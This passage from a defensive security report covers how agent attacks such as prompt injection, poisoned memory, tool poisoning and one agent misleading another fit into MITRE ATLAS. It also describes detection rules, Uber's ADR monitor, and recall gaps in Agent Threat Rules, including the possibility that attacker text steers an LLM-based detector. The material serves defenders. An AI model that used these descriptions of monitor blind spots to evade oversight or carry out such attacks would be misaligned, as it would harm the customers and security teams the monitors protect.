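The best argument for a separate tactic is that defenders need different evidence and remedies. Revoking a token doesn't help when one agent has misled another. Defenders need the text and origin of the messages and a record of who delegated which task, and they have to repair anything stored by the agents that read the messages. The people who manage logins may not be able to do any of this, so the work would fall to the agents' developers.

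These differences in evidence are real and are a good reason to add a technique, but they don't justify a new tactic. If they did, MITRE would need dozens of new tactics, because existing ones routinely contain techniques that leave different evidence. For example, Lateral Movement in ATLAS already includes stolen tokens, which defenders look for in login records, and phishing, which they look for in mail.

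A separate tactic would also be hard to apply. If an attacker misled a records agent into giving away its database key and then used the key to log in, the analyst would have to split a single advance through the system between two movement tactics.

As for cases, most of the evidence still comes from experiments, which is enough for a technique with the label Demonstrated.

Damianakis and Psounis would go further and treat an injection that travels between agents as an old method in a new channel. Their summary of model vendors' documents lists messages from subordinate agents among the inputs with no authority, along with web pages and tool outputs. In principle, then, a model should no more obey another agent's report than a stranger's web page. This is a sensible way to classify the text, but the help desk's investigators also need to know which agents the text passed through, and they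 can't learn that by classifying its wording.

MITRE could add a technique under Lateral Movement for influencing one agent through another, with a sub-technique for each route: a trusted message, shared memory, a delegated task or a shared tool server. It could also list LLM Prompt Self-Replication (T0061) under Lateral Movement as well as Persistence. The newer ATLAS entry on communication between agents may already cover part of this.

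### Studies that compare frameworks

Several studies report that existing frameworks cover agents badly. Their figures can look like support for new tactics, but they measure different things.

In a March 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues condensed about 1,700 candidate threats to 193, scored each framework on a three-point scale and set 2 as the minimum acceptable average. The frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, an agent's tendency to behave differently when given the same task twice, with a mean of 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340. Five threats had no coverage in any framework.

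The scale may also explain how OWASP's agent framework could reach 65.3 per cent overall when no framework covered a majority of the threats in any category. If scores run from 1 to 3, then 65.3 per cent of the maximum is an average of 1.96, and a framework that covered nothing would still get 33.3 per cent. Measured from that floor, OWASP's coverage is

(1.96 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.48,

or just under half. On the same basis, average coverage of non-determinism is about 12 per cent. If this reading is right, the headline figure makes the best framework look considerably better than it is.

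Many of the 193 threats are weaknesses in design, so low scores don't necessarily mean that ATLAS is missing attacks. One such weakness is approval fatigue, where employees get so many approval requests that they stop reading them. Another is a dashboard that shows harmless and dangerous actions in the same way. An attacker can exploit either, but a catalogue of attackers' methods isn't the natural place for advice on screen design.

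Chu's April 2026 survey combines its layers and classes of duration into a grid of 28 cells. According to Chu, seven cells contain no defence, and three of those seven contain documented attacks. The cells without a defence include attacks on the wider ecosystem of tools and suppliers that last across sessions. Research is also sparse on lasting or hidden attacks in the three highest layers, which cover coordination between agents, the ecosystem, and governance. These attacks make up six of the 28 cells (21 per cent) but only nine of Chu's 144 assignments of papers to cells (6.3 per cent).

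The grid is an imperfect guide to which defences are missing. Only 18 of the papers are mainly about defences, and the search left out most vendor advisories and red-team reports, so a cell may be empty even though a commercial product covers it, because nobody has written a paper about that product. Chu says the cell counts are accurate to within one at best, so a cell that shows no defence could really have one.

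Chu also argues mathematically that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. This would be a good reason to label ATLAS entries by layer, since the label would show where detection is needed, but many attacks cross layers. For example, if a hostile email enters the help desk's memory and later causes a database query, defenders could notice the attack at several layers.

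PIAtlas, the classification that Damianakis and Psounis propose, concerns only how an attacker constructs hostile text. It has six classes, one for each thing the text can manipulate:

- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
- how readable it is to a filter or reviewer
- the reason for complying
- the situation or role it describes
- the form of the answer it demands

Damianakis and Psounis placed categories from 44 earlier schemes on this scale and found that ATLAS, among others, mixes methods of constructing the attack text with delivery channels and goals. They regard this as a defect, which it is for someone building a text filter. But most ATLAS users have a different job. An incident responder, for example, needs to know that the text came by email, regardless of how it was worded, and that the attacker wanted data.

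Their data do support labels. They collected 444,498 attack instructions from 20 public datasets and used a language model to classify several thousand of them, and people then checked the labels. Attacks usually combined several techniques from only a few of the six classes. An analyst can give one attack several labels, and so could add a construction label without changing the existing ATLAS number. The label would be most useful for choosing test attacks, because the researchers found that common benchmarks for agents cover only part of the range of techniques. In one public contest, attackers who could adapt to the defences favoured methods that are underrepresented in the benchmarks.

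### OWASP's list, MAESTRO and SAFE-MCP

Other organisations have published schemes specifically for agents. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (December 2025) lists broad risks. MAESTRO, published in February 2025 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, divides an agent system into seven layers to identify what could go wrong within and between them. SAFE-MCP is an open-source catalogue of attacks on systems that use MCP.

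They are easiest to compare using a single event, such as an email that gets the help desk's planning agent to collect customer records for an invented audit.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Main users | Where the invented audit would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Attackers' goals and methods | Detection teams, incident responders and red teams | LLM Prompt Injection, under Execution |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Ten broad risks | Developers and managers deciding what to fix first | Agent Goal Hijack |
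| MAESTRO | Threats by layer of the system | Architects who model threats before building | Probably the Agent Ecosystem layer |
| SAFE-MCP | Attack techniques, under tactics from ATT&CK | Teams that build or defend MCP tools | Nowhere, unless the text came through MCP |

A place in OWASP's top ten means that a risk is important enough for developers to deal with, whether or not attackers pursue it as a step of its own. The list includes cascading failures and rogue agents, for example, and neither requires an attacker. Its separate entries for goal hijacking and insecure communication between agents therefore don't by themselves justify new tactics.

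SAFE-MCP is a better test of whether the old tactics are enough, because its authors were free to invent new ones. They kept ATT&CK's tactics and added the new material as techniques. However, SAFE-MCP covers only one protocol, and its authors may have valued compatibility with ATT&CK more than a perfect fit. MITRE also has reason to value that compatibility.

Teams can also combine the schemes. For example, an architect could use MAESTRO to find that the help desk's shared memory is exposed, a manager could use OWASP's list to justify spending money on the problem, and the detection team could then look up the specific techniques in ATLAS.

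### Checking claims about missing entries

Claims about gaps in ATLAS quickly go out of date. According to a draft Cloud Security Alliance note from March 2026, ATLAS has no tactics for Lateral Movement or Command and Control. The note's counts of tactics and techniques match those MITRE gave for version 5.0.0, from September 2025.

The claim about Command and Control was wrong even for that version, because MITRE had added the tactic in April 2024. The claim about Lateral Movement was true in September 2025, but MITRE added that tactic in October, before the note appeared. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, also reports 16 tactics for the November 2025 release.

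The note's six technique gaps need the same check. MITRE closed any gap concerning poisoned memory before the note was written, when it created the memory sub-technique (T0080.000) in September 2025. It also closed any gap concerning control of a victim's systems through the victim's own agent when it added T0108 in January 2026. MITRE created AI Agent Tool Poisoning (T0110) on 30 March 2026, so a draft from earlier that month could have correctly called poisoned tools a gap but been out of date within weeks.

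Any gaps that concern an altered goal or plan, or one agent misleading another, remain largely open in the July file. The complaint that ATLAS covers too little of how agents influence one another is therefore still fair. Adding a Lateral Movement tactic would not have resolved it, because ATLAS has had one for a year and the complaint still applies.

Anyone who proposes additions should also check the current numbering, so that two organisations don't use the same number for different attacks. The September 2025 list ended at T0086, so numbers from T0090 upwards would have looked free to anyone using it. By 5 November 2025, MITRE had used T0090 to T0095 for other techniques, including credential dumping and delayed instructions.

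### What splitting Defense Evasion cost

In ATT&CK version 19, released on 28 April 2026, MITRE replaced the Defense Evasion tactic with two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. Stealth covers attackers who avoid notice while security tools keep running, and Defense Impairment covers attackers who disable the tools or tamper with their records. The distinction is useful in practice because a disabled tool may leave a sudden gap in the logs, while a hidden intruder leaves logs that look normal.

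Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* notes that MITRE divided the techniques between the two tactics by the attacker's intent and put some under both.

Many companies had to respond. MITRE (2026) said in February that ATT&CK's users range from small organisations to the ten largest companies in the Fortune 500. That is MITRE's own publicity, but few would dispute that the catalogue is widely used. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* warned before the release that many detection tools, response plans and reports would need adjusting.

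Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains how users of its widely used security product can update their detection rules. Elastic updated the rules it supplies, but customers have to remap the rules they wrote themselves, starting with those for Impair Defenses (T1562), a technique that MITRE withdrew. Rules for the technique itself and two of its sub-techniques now belong to a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), and the other sub-techniques have new numbers.

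Customers then decide whether each remaining Defense Evasion rule detects hiding or disabling. A few rules belong under neither, because MITRE moved some techniques to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation. MITRE's machine-readable conversion table helps when one number replaces another, but someone has to read a company's own rule when the right tactic depends on what that rule was written to catch.

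The remapping also makes old and new alerts hard to compare. Stealth kept Defense Evasion's number, TA0005, and each alert in Elastic's product keeps the mapping its rule had when the alert was created. A search for TA0005 therefore returns old alerts about both hiding and disabling, but new alerts only about hiding. Suppose a company had 100 Defense Evasion alerts a month, 60 for hiding and 40 for disabling. After the remapping, its chart for TA0005 would fall to 60, and a manager could easily conclude that attacks had dropped by 40 per cent. Elastic advises customers who want a continuous series to search for both TA0005 and Defense Impairment's number, TA0112.

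MITRE eased the change by announcing the split months ahead at its ATT&CK conference, publishing its reasons in March and issuing transition guidance at release. People still had work to do because they had already written rules that relied on a tactic's old meaning.

New techniques make much less work for users. Version 19 also introduced entirely new techniques, such as Social Engineering (T1684), and Elastic tells customers that they don't need to remap anything for these. A new tactic would make almost as little work if it contained only new techniques. But a tactic for manipulated reasoning would have to take prompt injection and context poisoning from Execution and Persistence, or list them twice. Listing them twice would spare users the remapping, but one detection rule would then fill cells in two columns, and a company's coverage would seem to grow without any change in its defences.

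If MITRE carries the split over to ATLAS, the classification of Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081) will also depend on the attacker's intent. Switching off human approval would fit Defense Impairment, while planting covert instructions would fit Stealth. MITRE could make the split in the same release as any new techniques for agents, so that users review their rules only once.

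## Detection engineering for agent attacks

A security team has to write a rule to detect a technique, whichever tactic MITRE lists it under. The team needs to know what behaviour to look for, keep records that show it, test the rule, and decide what to do when it fires. A catalogue entry helps mainly with knowing what behaviour to look for.

### From a catalogue entry to an alert

Exfiltration through an agent's tool (T0086) is a good technique to start with because attackers have already used it. At the three-agent help desk, an outsider's email might get the records agent to look up another customer, and the mail agent would then send that customer's details to the outsider.

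The attack needs text from an outsider, access to private data and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in an essay that *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) cites. But a rule that fired whenever all three came together would be useless at the help desk, because they come together in every ordinary case, such as a billing complaint. The theft differs only in that the data belong to someone other than the recipient, so the rule has to compare the two:

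```
WHEN an agent asks to send message M outside the company
LET  READS = customer records that M could draw on
IF   an outsider's text could have influenced M or any lookup in READS
AND  any record in READS belongs to someone other than M's verified recipient
THEN hold M and alert an analyst
```

The software can't observe which words caused a model to act, so "could have influenced" has to be a cautious approximation. It covers any outside text in the context of the agent that acted or of an agent that passed on the task, including text that arrived as a summary or a stored note. Almost every help-desk case meets this condition, so detection depends mostly on the comparison of customers. The condition is still useful because it excludes letters that employees send themselves and points the analyst to the text that may have caused the problem.

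The test for which records a message "could draw on" is also approximate. The software could search the message for account numbers, but an agent might reword or encode them. Counting every record the agents looked up for the case is safer but causes more false alarms. The recipient's identity has to come from a login or a confirmed address, not from the text of an email.

The team then needs test cases, including some that shouldn't trigger the rule.

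| Test case | Expected result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks about their own bill and gets an answer | No alert | Ordinary work |
| An outsider's email gets the agents to send them another customer's record | Alert | The basic attack |
| The same request reaches the planning agent in a note saved three weeks earlier | Alert | Whether the software keeps track of where a note came from |
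| An agent puts the record in a calendar invitation instead of an email | Alert | Whether the rule covers every tool that can send data |
| An accountant asks about a client who has authorised them | No alert | Whether the rule can use recorded permissions |
| An attacker gets the agents to change a customer's email address, then asks for that customer's record | No alert, although this is an attack | A known gap |

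The rule as written would fail the accountant test until the team added a list of authorised representatives. It can't detect the last attack because the agents have accepted a false address, so the recipient appears to be the right customer. If the team doesn't record this gap, a colleague may assume that the rule covers every theft through email. Passing every test only shows that a rule works on a handful of examples, so the team would still need to run the technique against the live system.

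When the rule fires, the software holds the message and an analyst reads the outsider's text. If it is an attack, the analyst suspends the case, finds every note that came from the email, and checks any other case in which an agent read one of those notes. If it is a false alarm, the analyst releases the message, and the customer has waited longer for a reply. Running the rule on yesterday's logs would delay nobody, but the company would find out only after the data had gone.

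### Records that ordinary logs lack

Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records the programs, files and network connections on each computer. During the theft, the logs would contain the same entries as during an ordinary billing complaint. The endpoint log would list the agents' usual programs, the database log would contain a valid query from the records agent's account, and the network log would show an encrypted connection to the mail server.

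To detect reasoning-layer attacks and agent-to-agent movement, the team needs records from the software that runs the agents.

| Record | What an analyst can learn from it | What endpoint and network logs usually contain instead |
|---|---|---|
| Source of each input | Whether a stranger's text was in the agent's context | A file read or an incoming connection |
| Tool name, arguments and result | Which customer the agent looked up, and what it sent to whom | A program running, or encrypted traffic |
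| Message sender and recipient | Which agent passed a false report or instruction to another | Traffic between two programs, or nothing if both agents run in one program |
| Delegation chain | Whose request started the task, and with what permissions | The account of the last agent only |
| Memory writes and reads | When a false note entered the store, and which cases it affected | A change to a database file |
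| Versions of the goal and plan | When a harmful step appeared | Usually nothing |

ATT&CK wasn't designed around such records. Its "data components" are the kinds of evidence that defenders can collect. The components that MITRE updated in October 2025 include process creation, file access and network traffic, but none is specifically for prompts, delegated tasks or an agent's memory. The closest is the general component for application logs. A year later, ATT&CK still had 106 components for company networks.

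These records are also sensitive because they contain whatever customers and employees wrote, so a log of every prompt would be a valuable target. Uber collects such records from its employees' coding assistants. It removes passwords and keys where it can, keeps the redacted records for 13 months and lets only security staff read them.

### OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions

If every agent framework names these records differently, a rule written for one won't work on another. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, is working on conventions for AI systems. The conventions use spans, each of which records a single operation, such as invoking an agent or executing a tool, and can be linked to the operation that started it. According to Greptime (2026), recent versions of the conventions added details of tool calls (1.38), MCP (1.39), document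 retrieval (1.40) and workflows (1.41).

The conventions are still unstable. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository, which the project set up in June 2026. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that as of 21 August this repository had no official release and the conventions still had the status "Development". Conventions with that status can change in ways that break detection rules. Version 1.37, for instance, replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a rule that filtered on the old name would find nothing in the new records and raise no error. A team can use the conventions now, but it should pin the version and rerun its tests before every upgrade.

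Default settings also affect what evidence is logged. OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, notes that recording the content of prompts and responses is optional. Without these records, an investigator might learn that the planning agent ran but not what it had read.

The changes Greptime lists do not include a field that records whether text came from an outsider. The help desk's developers would have to add one and ensure that each summary and note inherited it. They would also need to connect cases through memory. A trace, the set of linked spans for one request, normally ends with that request, so a note written in March and read in April appears in two unconnected traces. Saving the first trace's identifier with the note would let the developers link the two.

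### ADR at Uber

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agentic AI Detection and Response, a system Uber built to monitor AI coding assistants on its MacBooks. After more than ten months, it covered over 7,200 computers and processed more than 10,000 agent sessions a day.

The sensor reads the local history files of Cursor, Cline and Claude Code. It reconstructs each session from the user's prompt, the agent's written reasoning, and the tool calls with their inputs and results. It also lists the MCP servers and software packages available to the agent. If a user asks for a summary of a support ticket and the agent then reads login keys and contacts a website, a single record shows the mismatch. Uber considered intercepting the agents' traffic at a gateway, but that would have required changes to the assistants and missed some of the context.

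To detect attacks, one language model screens every session and passes anything that isn't clearly harmless to a second model. The second model investigates, and can read a tool's source code, look up known attack patterns and check company policy. In the published tests, these models were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

A separate component, the Explorer, looks for attacks that the detector might miss. It generates variants of known attacks, runs them in isolation and scores each one:

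*F* = *ε* × *σ* × *τ*^*α*

Here *ε* is how far the attack progresses, *σ* is how harmless it appears and *τ* is how much damage it could do. Uber sets *α* at 1.2, which gives extra weight to damage. The best variants produce new ones, and the Explorer adds successful attacks to the patterns that the second model consults. The search is guaranteed to end because the share of variants that survive, multiplied by the number of new variants each produces, is below one. An infection dies out under the same condition. However, the search may end without finding the hardest attacks.

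Li and colleagues drew on ATLAS, OWASP, published incidents and Uber's own records to define five tactics and 17 techniques. They tested the detector on 42 attacks that covered all of them.

| Tactic | Techniques | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access & Execution | Insecure supply chain; indirect prompt injection; control-flow hijacking; code interpreter abuse; insecure output handling; tool rug pull | 13 of 19 |
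| Permission Abuse | Exploitation of excessive tool permissions; agent identity spoofing | 1 of 5 |
| Security Control Bypass | Tool shadowing; tool hallucination manipulation; malicious agent collusion | 5 of 5 |
| Reasoning & Data Manipulation | Unvetted MCP server connection; semantic data poisoning; long-term goal hijacking; temporal data attack | 5 of 9 |
| Operational Impact | Agent-facilitated resource exhaustion; model-layer denial of service | 4 of 4 |

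Unlike ATLAS, this scheme has a tactic for reasoning. But the tactic also includes connecting to an unvetted server, which need not change an agent's reasoning. A reasoning tactic in ATLAS would have the same boundary problem. The weakest result, on permission abuse, matters most for the help desk, where the records agent leaks data using permissions it is supposed to have. However, five attacks are too few to give a reliable rate.

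The full test set, ADR-Bench, adds 260 harmless tasks. Its tasks average 28.5 tool calls, drawn from 729 tools on 133 MCP servers. Li and colleagues compared ADR with three other detectors: ALRPHFS, which matches behaviour against learned attack patterns; GuardAgent, which checks actions against written policies; and LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source guardrail. They also used AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection.

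| Detector | ADR-Bench: attacks caught, of 42 | ADR-Bench: false alarms, of 260 | AgentDojo: attacks caught, of 38 | AgentDojo: false alarms, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 (67%) | 0 | 38 (100%) | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 (40%) | 34 | 32 (84%) | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 (21%) | 30 | 27 (71%) | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 (19%) | 40 | 37 (97%) | 21 |

ADR did best on both tests, but it had an advantage on the first because its second model uses a collection of attack patterns organised by the same 17 techniques as the test. Most of the paper's researchers also work for Uber or did the work as interns there. The AgentDojo comparison is fairer. On that test, ALRPHFS raised no more false alarms than ADR, and LlamaFirewall missed only one attack.

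The absence of false alarms on ADR-Bench also calls for caution, because the benchmark has only 260 harmless tasks. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of about 1.1 per cent would raise no false alarms on them about 5 per cent of the time. At 10,000 sessions a day, a 1.1 per cent rate would mean more than 100 false alarms.

In production, analysts judged 49 per cent of ADR's alerts to be false. Another 17 per cent were genuine detections of harmless activity, mostly by Uber's own security testers, and 34 per cent were real problems, most often exposed passwords and keys. Li and colleagues say that many of the false alerts came from complicated but harmless sessions that the system had passed to a person as a precaution. Passing them on was reasonable, but analysts still had to read them. The paper doesn't give the number of alerts, so readers can't calculate the false-alarm rate per session.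 The number of real attacks the system missed is also unknown.

Removing the first screening step raised recall on ADR-Bench from 67 to 80 per cent, with two false alarms. The screening model must have dismissed several attacks that the second model would have caught. Removing access to the tools' source code lowered recall to 57 per cent, while removing the policy check made almost no difference. Some of the percentages imply totals of 40 or 41 attacks instead of 42, so small differences between these runs mean little.

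ADR cost about 2.4 cents and took 18.5 seconds per task. But its sensor ran only once an hour, so passwords had often left the company by the time an alert appeared. Uber therefore added a filter that checks prompts for passwords and keys and blocks them before they reach the assistant. Of 212 items it flagged, 206 were real passwords or keys. Li and colleagues found that simple patterns like the filter's work well for fixed strings but fail when detection depends on what a tool does or why an agent is using it.

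Both of the main detector's models read text that an attacker may have written, so the attacker can address instructions to the detector as well as to the agent. This weakness is harder to fix. Li and colleagues list the risk, but the measures they describe (fixed model versions, controlled changes and repeated tests) mainly protect against accidental changes. ADR monitors individual assistants on laptops, and the paper leaves protocols for coordination between agents to future work.

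### Agent Threat Rules

Agent Threat Rules (ATR) is an open-source collection of more than 400 detection rules for agents. Each rule specifies a text pattern, the field to search (such as a prompt or a tool's arguments) and test cases. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* reports the project's recall on eight sets of hostile text, and ATR's *Data, benchmarks, and honest limitations* adds a ninth, PINT.

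| Test set | Recall |
|---|---|
| garak: jailbreaks collected in the wild | 98.0% |
| HackAPrompt | 66.0% |
| PINT | 61.2% |
| garak: all kinds of probe | 38.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 5.0% |
| HarmBench | 2.5% |
| AdvBench | 1.3% |
| PromptBench | 0.0% |
| PromptInject | 0.0% |

Both garak results come from NVIDIA's open-source tool for testing language models. The high score is for publicly shared jailbreaks, many of which use recognisable wording. That set contains 666 samples, according to a copy of the project's earlier documentation on the website pkgstats. The broader set includes many other kinds of attack, and the rules missed more than 60 per cent of it.

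Some of the lowest scores, those on AdvBench and HarmBench, matter less because these datasets consist largely of plain requests for harmful material, with no attempt to hijack an agent that a pattern could match. The low score on PromptInject is more serious because it tests attempts to override an application's instructions, which the rules are meant to detect.

All of these rules had passed their own tests, as the project's maintainer, Adam Lin, said when he discussed the zero scores. A rule's tests usually contain the wording its author had in mind, but an attacker can rephrase the same instruction or write it in another language. The project acknowledges this limit and recommends sandboxes, controls on credentials and human review for risky actions. It also deserves credit for publishing the zeros, since the 98 per cent alone would give readers a very different impression.

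### Why a mapped technique may go undetected

ATR's rules map to 78 of the 85 techniques in the SAFE-MCP catalogue, which is 91.8 per cent coverage. A technique counts as covered if it has at least one rule, however narrow, so coverage doesn't measure recall, the share of attacks that the rules catch.

Suppose the help desk's agents can send data out through ten tools, including email, and the team's rule for T0086 checks only email. If attackers used all ten tools equally often and the rule caught every attack that used email, recall would be 10 per cent. The team's chart would still show the technique as covered, even if a spelling mistake stopped the rule from ever firing.

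There is good evidence of this problem in conventional security. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined the rules of three commercial products as they stood in October 2022. Each product covered 48 to 55 per cent of ATT&CK's techniques. Without low-risk and medium-risk rules, which analysts are less likely to prioritise, coverage fell to about 25 per cent. Of the 191 techniques, 53 had no rule in any product, partly because some happen outside a company's computers and rules for others would cause too many false alarms.

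The products also labelled the same attacks differently. For 19 of the 37 threats that at least two products had rules for, no two products shared a technique label. For example, Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses, but Elastic filed its rule under Command and Control and Splunk under Exfiltration. Both choices are defensible, but an analyst could draw different conclusions about the attacker's goal depending on which product raised the alert. Two companies' coverage charts are therefore hard to compare even when their defences are similar.

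Virkud and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to a mismatch between rules, which detect particular procedures, and coverage charts, which count techniques. Each technique may include an unlimited number of procedures. The mismatch is probably worse for agents, because an attacker can create a new procedure by rewording a sentence.

Some practitioners want to count procedures instead. At MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* (2025), Billy Purnell of Lloyds Banking Group proposed a common format for recording them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has since introduced implementation coverage, a measure meant to capture the depth of detection as well as its breadth. The help desk's team could apply the idea by replacing the coloured cell for T0086 with a short statement, such as "four of ten sending tools tested, three detected, last run in September". No such list can be complete, but a reader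 would know what the team had tried.

### When most alerts are false

A rule with high recall can still produce alerts that are mostly wrong, because attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls, of which 100 are malicious. A rule catches 90 per cent of the malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It produces

100 × 0.9 = 90 true alerts

and

999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts.

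The share of alerts that are real, known as precision, is

90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8 per cent.

A rule that correctly classifies 99.9 per cent of harmless calls is therefore wrong in about 11 of every 12 alerts. Even perfect recall, with all 100 malicious calls caught, would raise precision only to about 9 per cent. Reducing the false-positive rate has a much larger effect.

| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
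|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | About 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | About 10 | 90% |

Whether 8 per cent is acceptable depends on the number of alerts and what happens after each one. At ten minutes per alert, 1,090 alerts take about 180 hours. If a million calls is a year's traffic, that's half an hour a day, which is little work for finding 90 malicious calls. If it is a single day's traffic, the company would need more than 20 analysts working eight-hour shifts. False alarms do more harm when the response is automatic, since a rule that holds messages would delay about 1,000 harmless ones.

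Test sets can hide this problem. In ADR-Bench, 14 per cent of tasks are attacks, compared with 0.01 per cent of calls in this example. ALRPHFS had a precision of 33 per cent, a recall of 40 per cent and a false-positive rate of 13 per cent on ADR-Bench. With the same recall and false-positive rate, about one alert in 3,200 would be real if one task in 10,000 were an attack.

Judging whole tasks instead of single calls can reduce false alerts. At 28.5 calls per task, a million calls make about 35,000 tasks, and a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate per task would produce 35 false alerts. If the 100 malicious calls came from ten attacks and the rule caught nine, about 20 per cent of alerts would be real. This works only if the rule uses the whole task to reach its decision. A rule that checked each call separately and flagged the task if any call looked suspicious would have about 28 chances per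 task to make a mistake.

### Detection strategies and ambiguous techniques

MITRE has moved ATT&CK towards rules that combine several events. Version 18, released in October 2025, replaced the detection notes under each technique with detection strategies and analytics. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) describes a strategy as a high-level approach to detecting a technique, and analytics as the details for particular platforms. Many strategies describe a chain of behaviour. One for compromised software updates looks for an installer that writes a file, the first run of that file, and then an unusual outgoing connection or a problem with the file's signature. The help-desk rule also describes a sequence, in which a lookup is followed by a message.

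According to MITRE, version 20 has 703 detection strategies for company networks and 1,770 analytics. It has 706 techniques and sub-techniques, so there is about one strategy for each. A strategy gives a team somewhere to start, but it doesn't show that the technique is easy to detect or that anyone has measured how many false alarms its analytics would cause at a particular company.

MITRE's *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) deals with those false alarms more directly. It defines an ambiguous technique as one whose observable traces aren't enough to determine intent. Its example, like Strom and colleagues', is the discovery of a computer's network settings. The records agent's customer lookup is ambiguous in the same way.

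They suggest three kinds of context to tell harmless and malicious uses apart. Peripheral context comes from outside the company, such as a warning that criminals are sending hostile emails to help desks. Chain-level context is what happened before, after or alongside the action. Technique-level context concerns the action itself: who did it, what it involved, and when and where it happened. For the customer lookup, "who" should include the whole delegation chain, because the lookup always runs under the records agent's account. "What" includes the customer's identity and the number of records, and "where" includes the destination of the reply.

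A team can then combine these signals in two ways. Direct correlation requires a set of actions, each of which depends on an earlier one. It suits the help-desk rule, because the mail agent can't send a record that no agent has read. Loose correlation adds up weaker signals about the same user or system, in any order. It would suit detecting an attacker exploring the help desk, perhaps through several emails that ask what tools the agents have, followed by a few failed lookups. Feffer and colleagues report that strict sequences often have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. This fits what is known about attacks on agents, which skip and repeat stages.

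Combining signals reduces false alarms only if the signals rarely occur together in harmless work. At the help desk, the outsider's text, the customer lookup and the reply routinely occur together, so combining them doesn't reduce false alarms. A mismatch between the customer looked up and the recipient of the reply is much rarer, so it improves precision the most.

Since a company can't keep every record, Cunningham and Feffer (2026), in *Context to Confidence*, propose a way to choose. They look for the smallest set of logs that can still separate malicious from harmless activity, and score each log on six measures:

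- fidelity, or how rich and precise the data are
- noise, or how much data the log generates
- timeliness, or how soon a record arrives after the event
- robustness, or how hard it is for an attacker to avoid leaving a trace
- coverage of different ways to carry out the technique
- context that helps to establish intent

They treat cost separately because it varies between companies. Uber's sensor would score well for fidelity and context but poorly for timeliness, since it runs only once an hour. A check inside the help desk's mail tool would be more timely but would have less context unless the software passed along the customer's identity and the delegation chain with each message.

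Seven companies, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike, helped validate the scoring. Cunningham and Feffer write that attackers "won't stand a chance" against defenders who use such methods, but give no recall or false-alarm figures to support this. They ask users to report changes in their false alarms and missed detections, which would be much better evidence. The worked examples cover conventional systems, so a team with agents would have to score its own prompt logs and memory records.

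Context doesn't help much when an attack looks ordinary in every respect. In the last test case, the attacker changes a customer's email address and later asks for that customer's record, so the account, the lookup and the recipient all match. The help desk could reduce this risk by notifying the old address after every change and withholding account details from the new one for a few days.

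## Purple-team exercises on agent systems

A detection rule that passes its test cases can still fail on the live system, perhaps because an agent drops a label or the software never logs a tool call. In a purple-team exercise, attackers and defenders look for such faults together by running one technique at a time. The defenders know what is coming, so the exercise doesn't show whether they would notice a real intruder. A red team working in secret can test that. CISA describes a test of a conventional network in which the red team took over the whole Windows domain and reached an outside partner organisation. The defenders didn't detect the team during the first phase. In a purple-team exercise, they would have checked their records after the first step and fixed what was missing before the second.

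### Choosing and running the steps

The team first chooses techniques that could plausibly work against its own system. Security leaders sometimes focus on attacks that don't apply to theirs. The March edition of *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes an organisation whose leaders wanted protection against model theft and poisoned training data. Their application sent its requests to another company's model, so they had neither a model nor training data of their own to protect. Mandiant found more ordinary flaws elsewhere. In one case, developers had stored chatbot conversations in the browser's history, where someone with access to the user's computer could steal or alter them.

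The three-agent help desk accepts email from anyone and has a shared memory store, so hostile emails and poisoned notes are plausible attacks. If the company rents its model, the team can test attacks on training data later. The team could start with theft through an agent's tools (T0086), which ATLAS labels Realized and for which it already has a rule.

Recent incidents can also suggest steps. The September edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes an intruder who hijacked a software company developer's session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a package that the intruder had poisoned, and the intruder then spread a worm through about 100 internal code repositories. Another software company could turn each of these stages into a test. The help desk's agents don't install software, so its team would learn little from copying this attack.

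For each step, the team writes down in advance which records and alerts it expects. It also needs evidence of what happened that doesn't depend on the logs under test, such as a made-up account number arriving in a test mailbox. Each step has four possible results: the agent ignores the attack, the attack works without leaving a record, it works and leaves a record but raises no alert, or it works and raises an alert.

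If the agent ignores the attack, the exercise hasn't tested whether the team would detect a successful one. The team can still test this by setting up the next step by hand, for instance by writing a false note directly into the memory store. However, this test doesn't show that an outsider could have planted the note.

After each repair, the team reruns the attack step along with some ordinary cases. The ordinary cases would expose a rule that catches the attack only by holding every outgoing message, including legitimate ones.

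### Scope and safeguards

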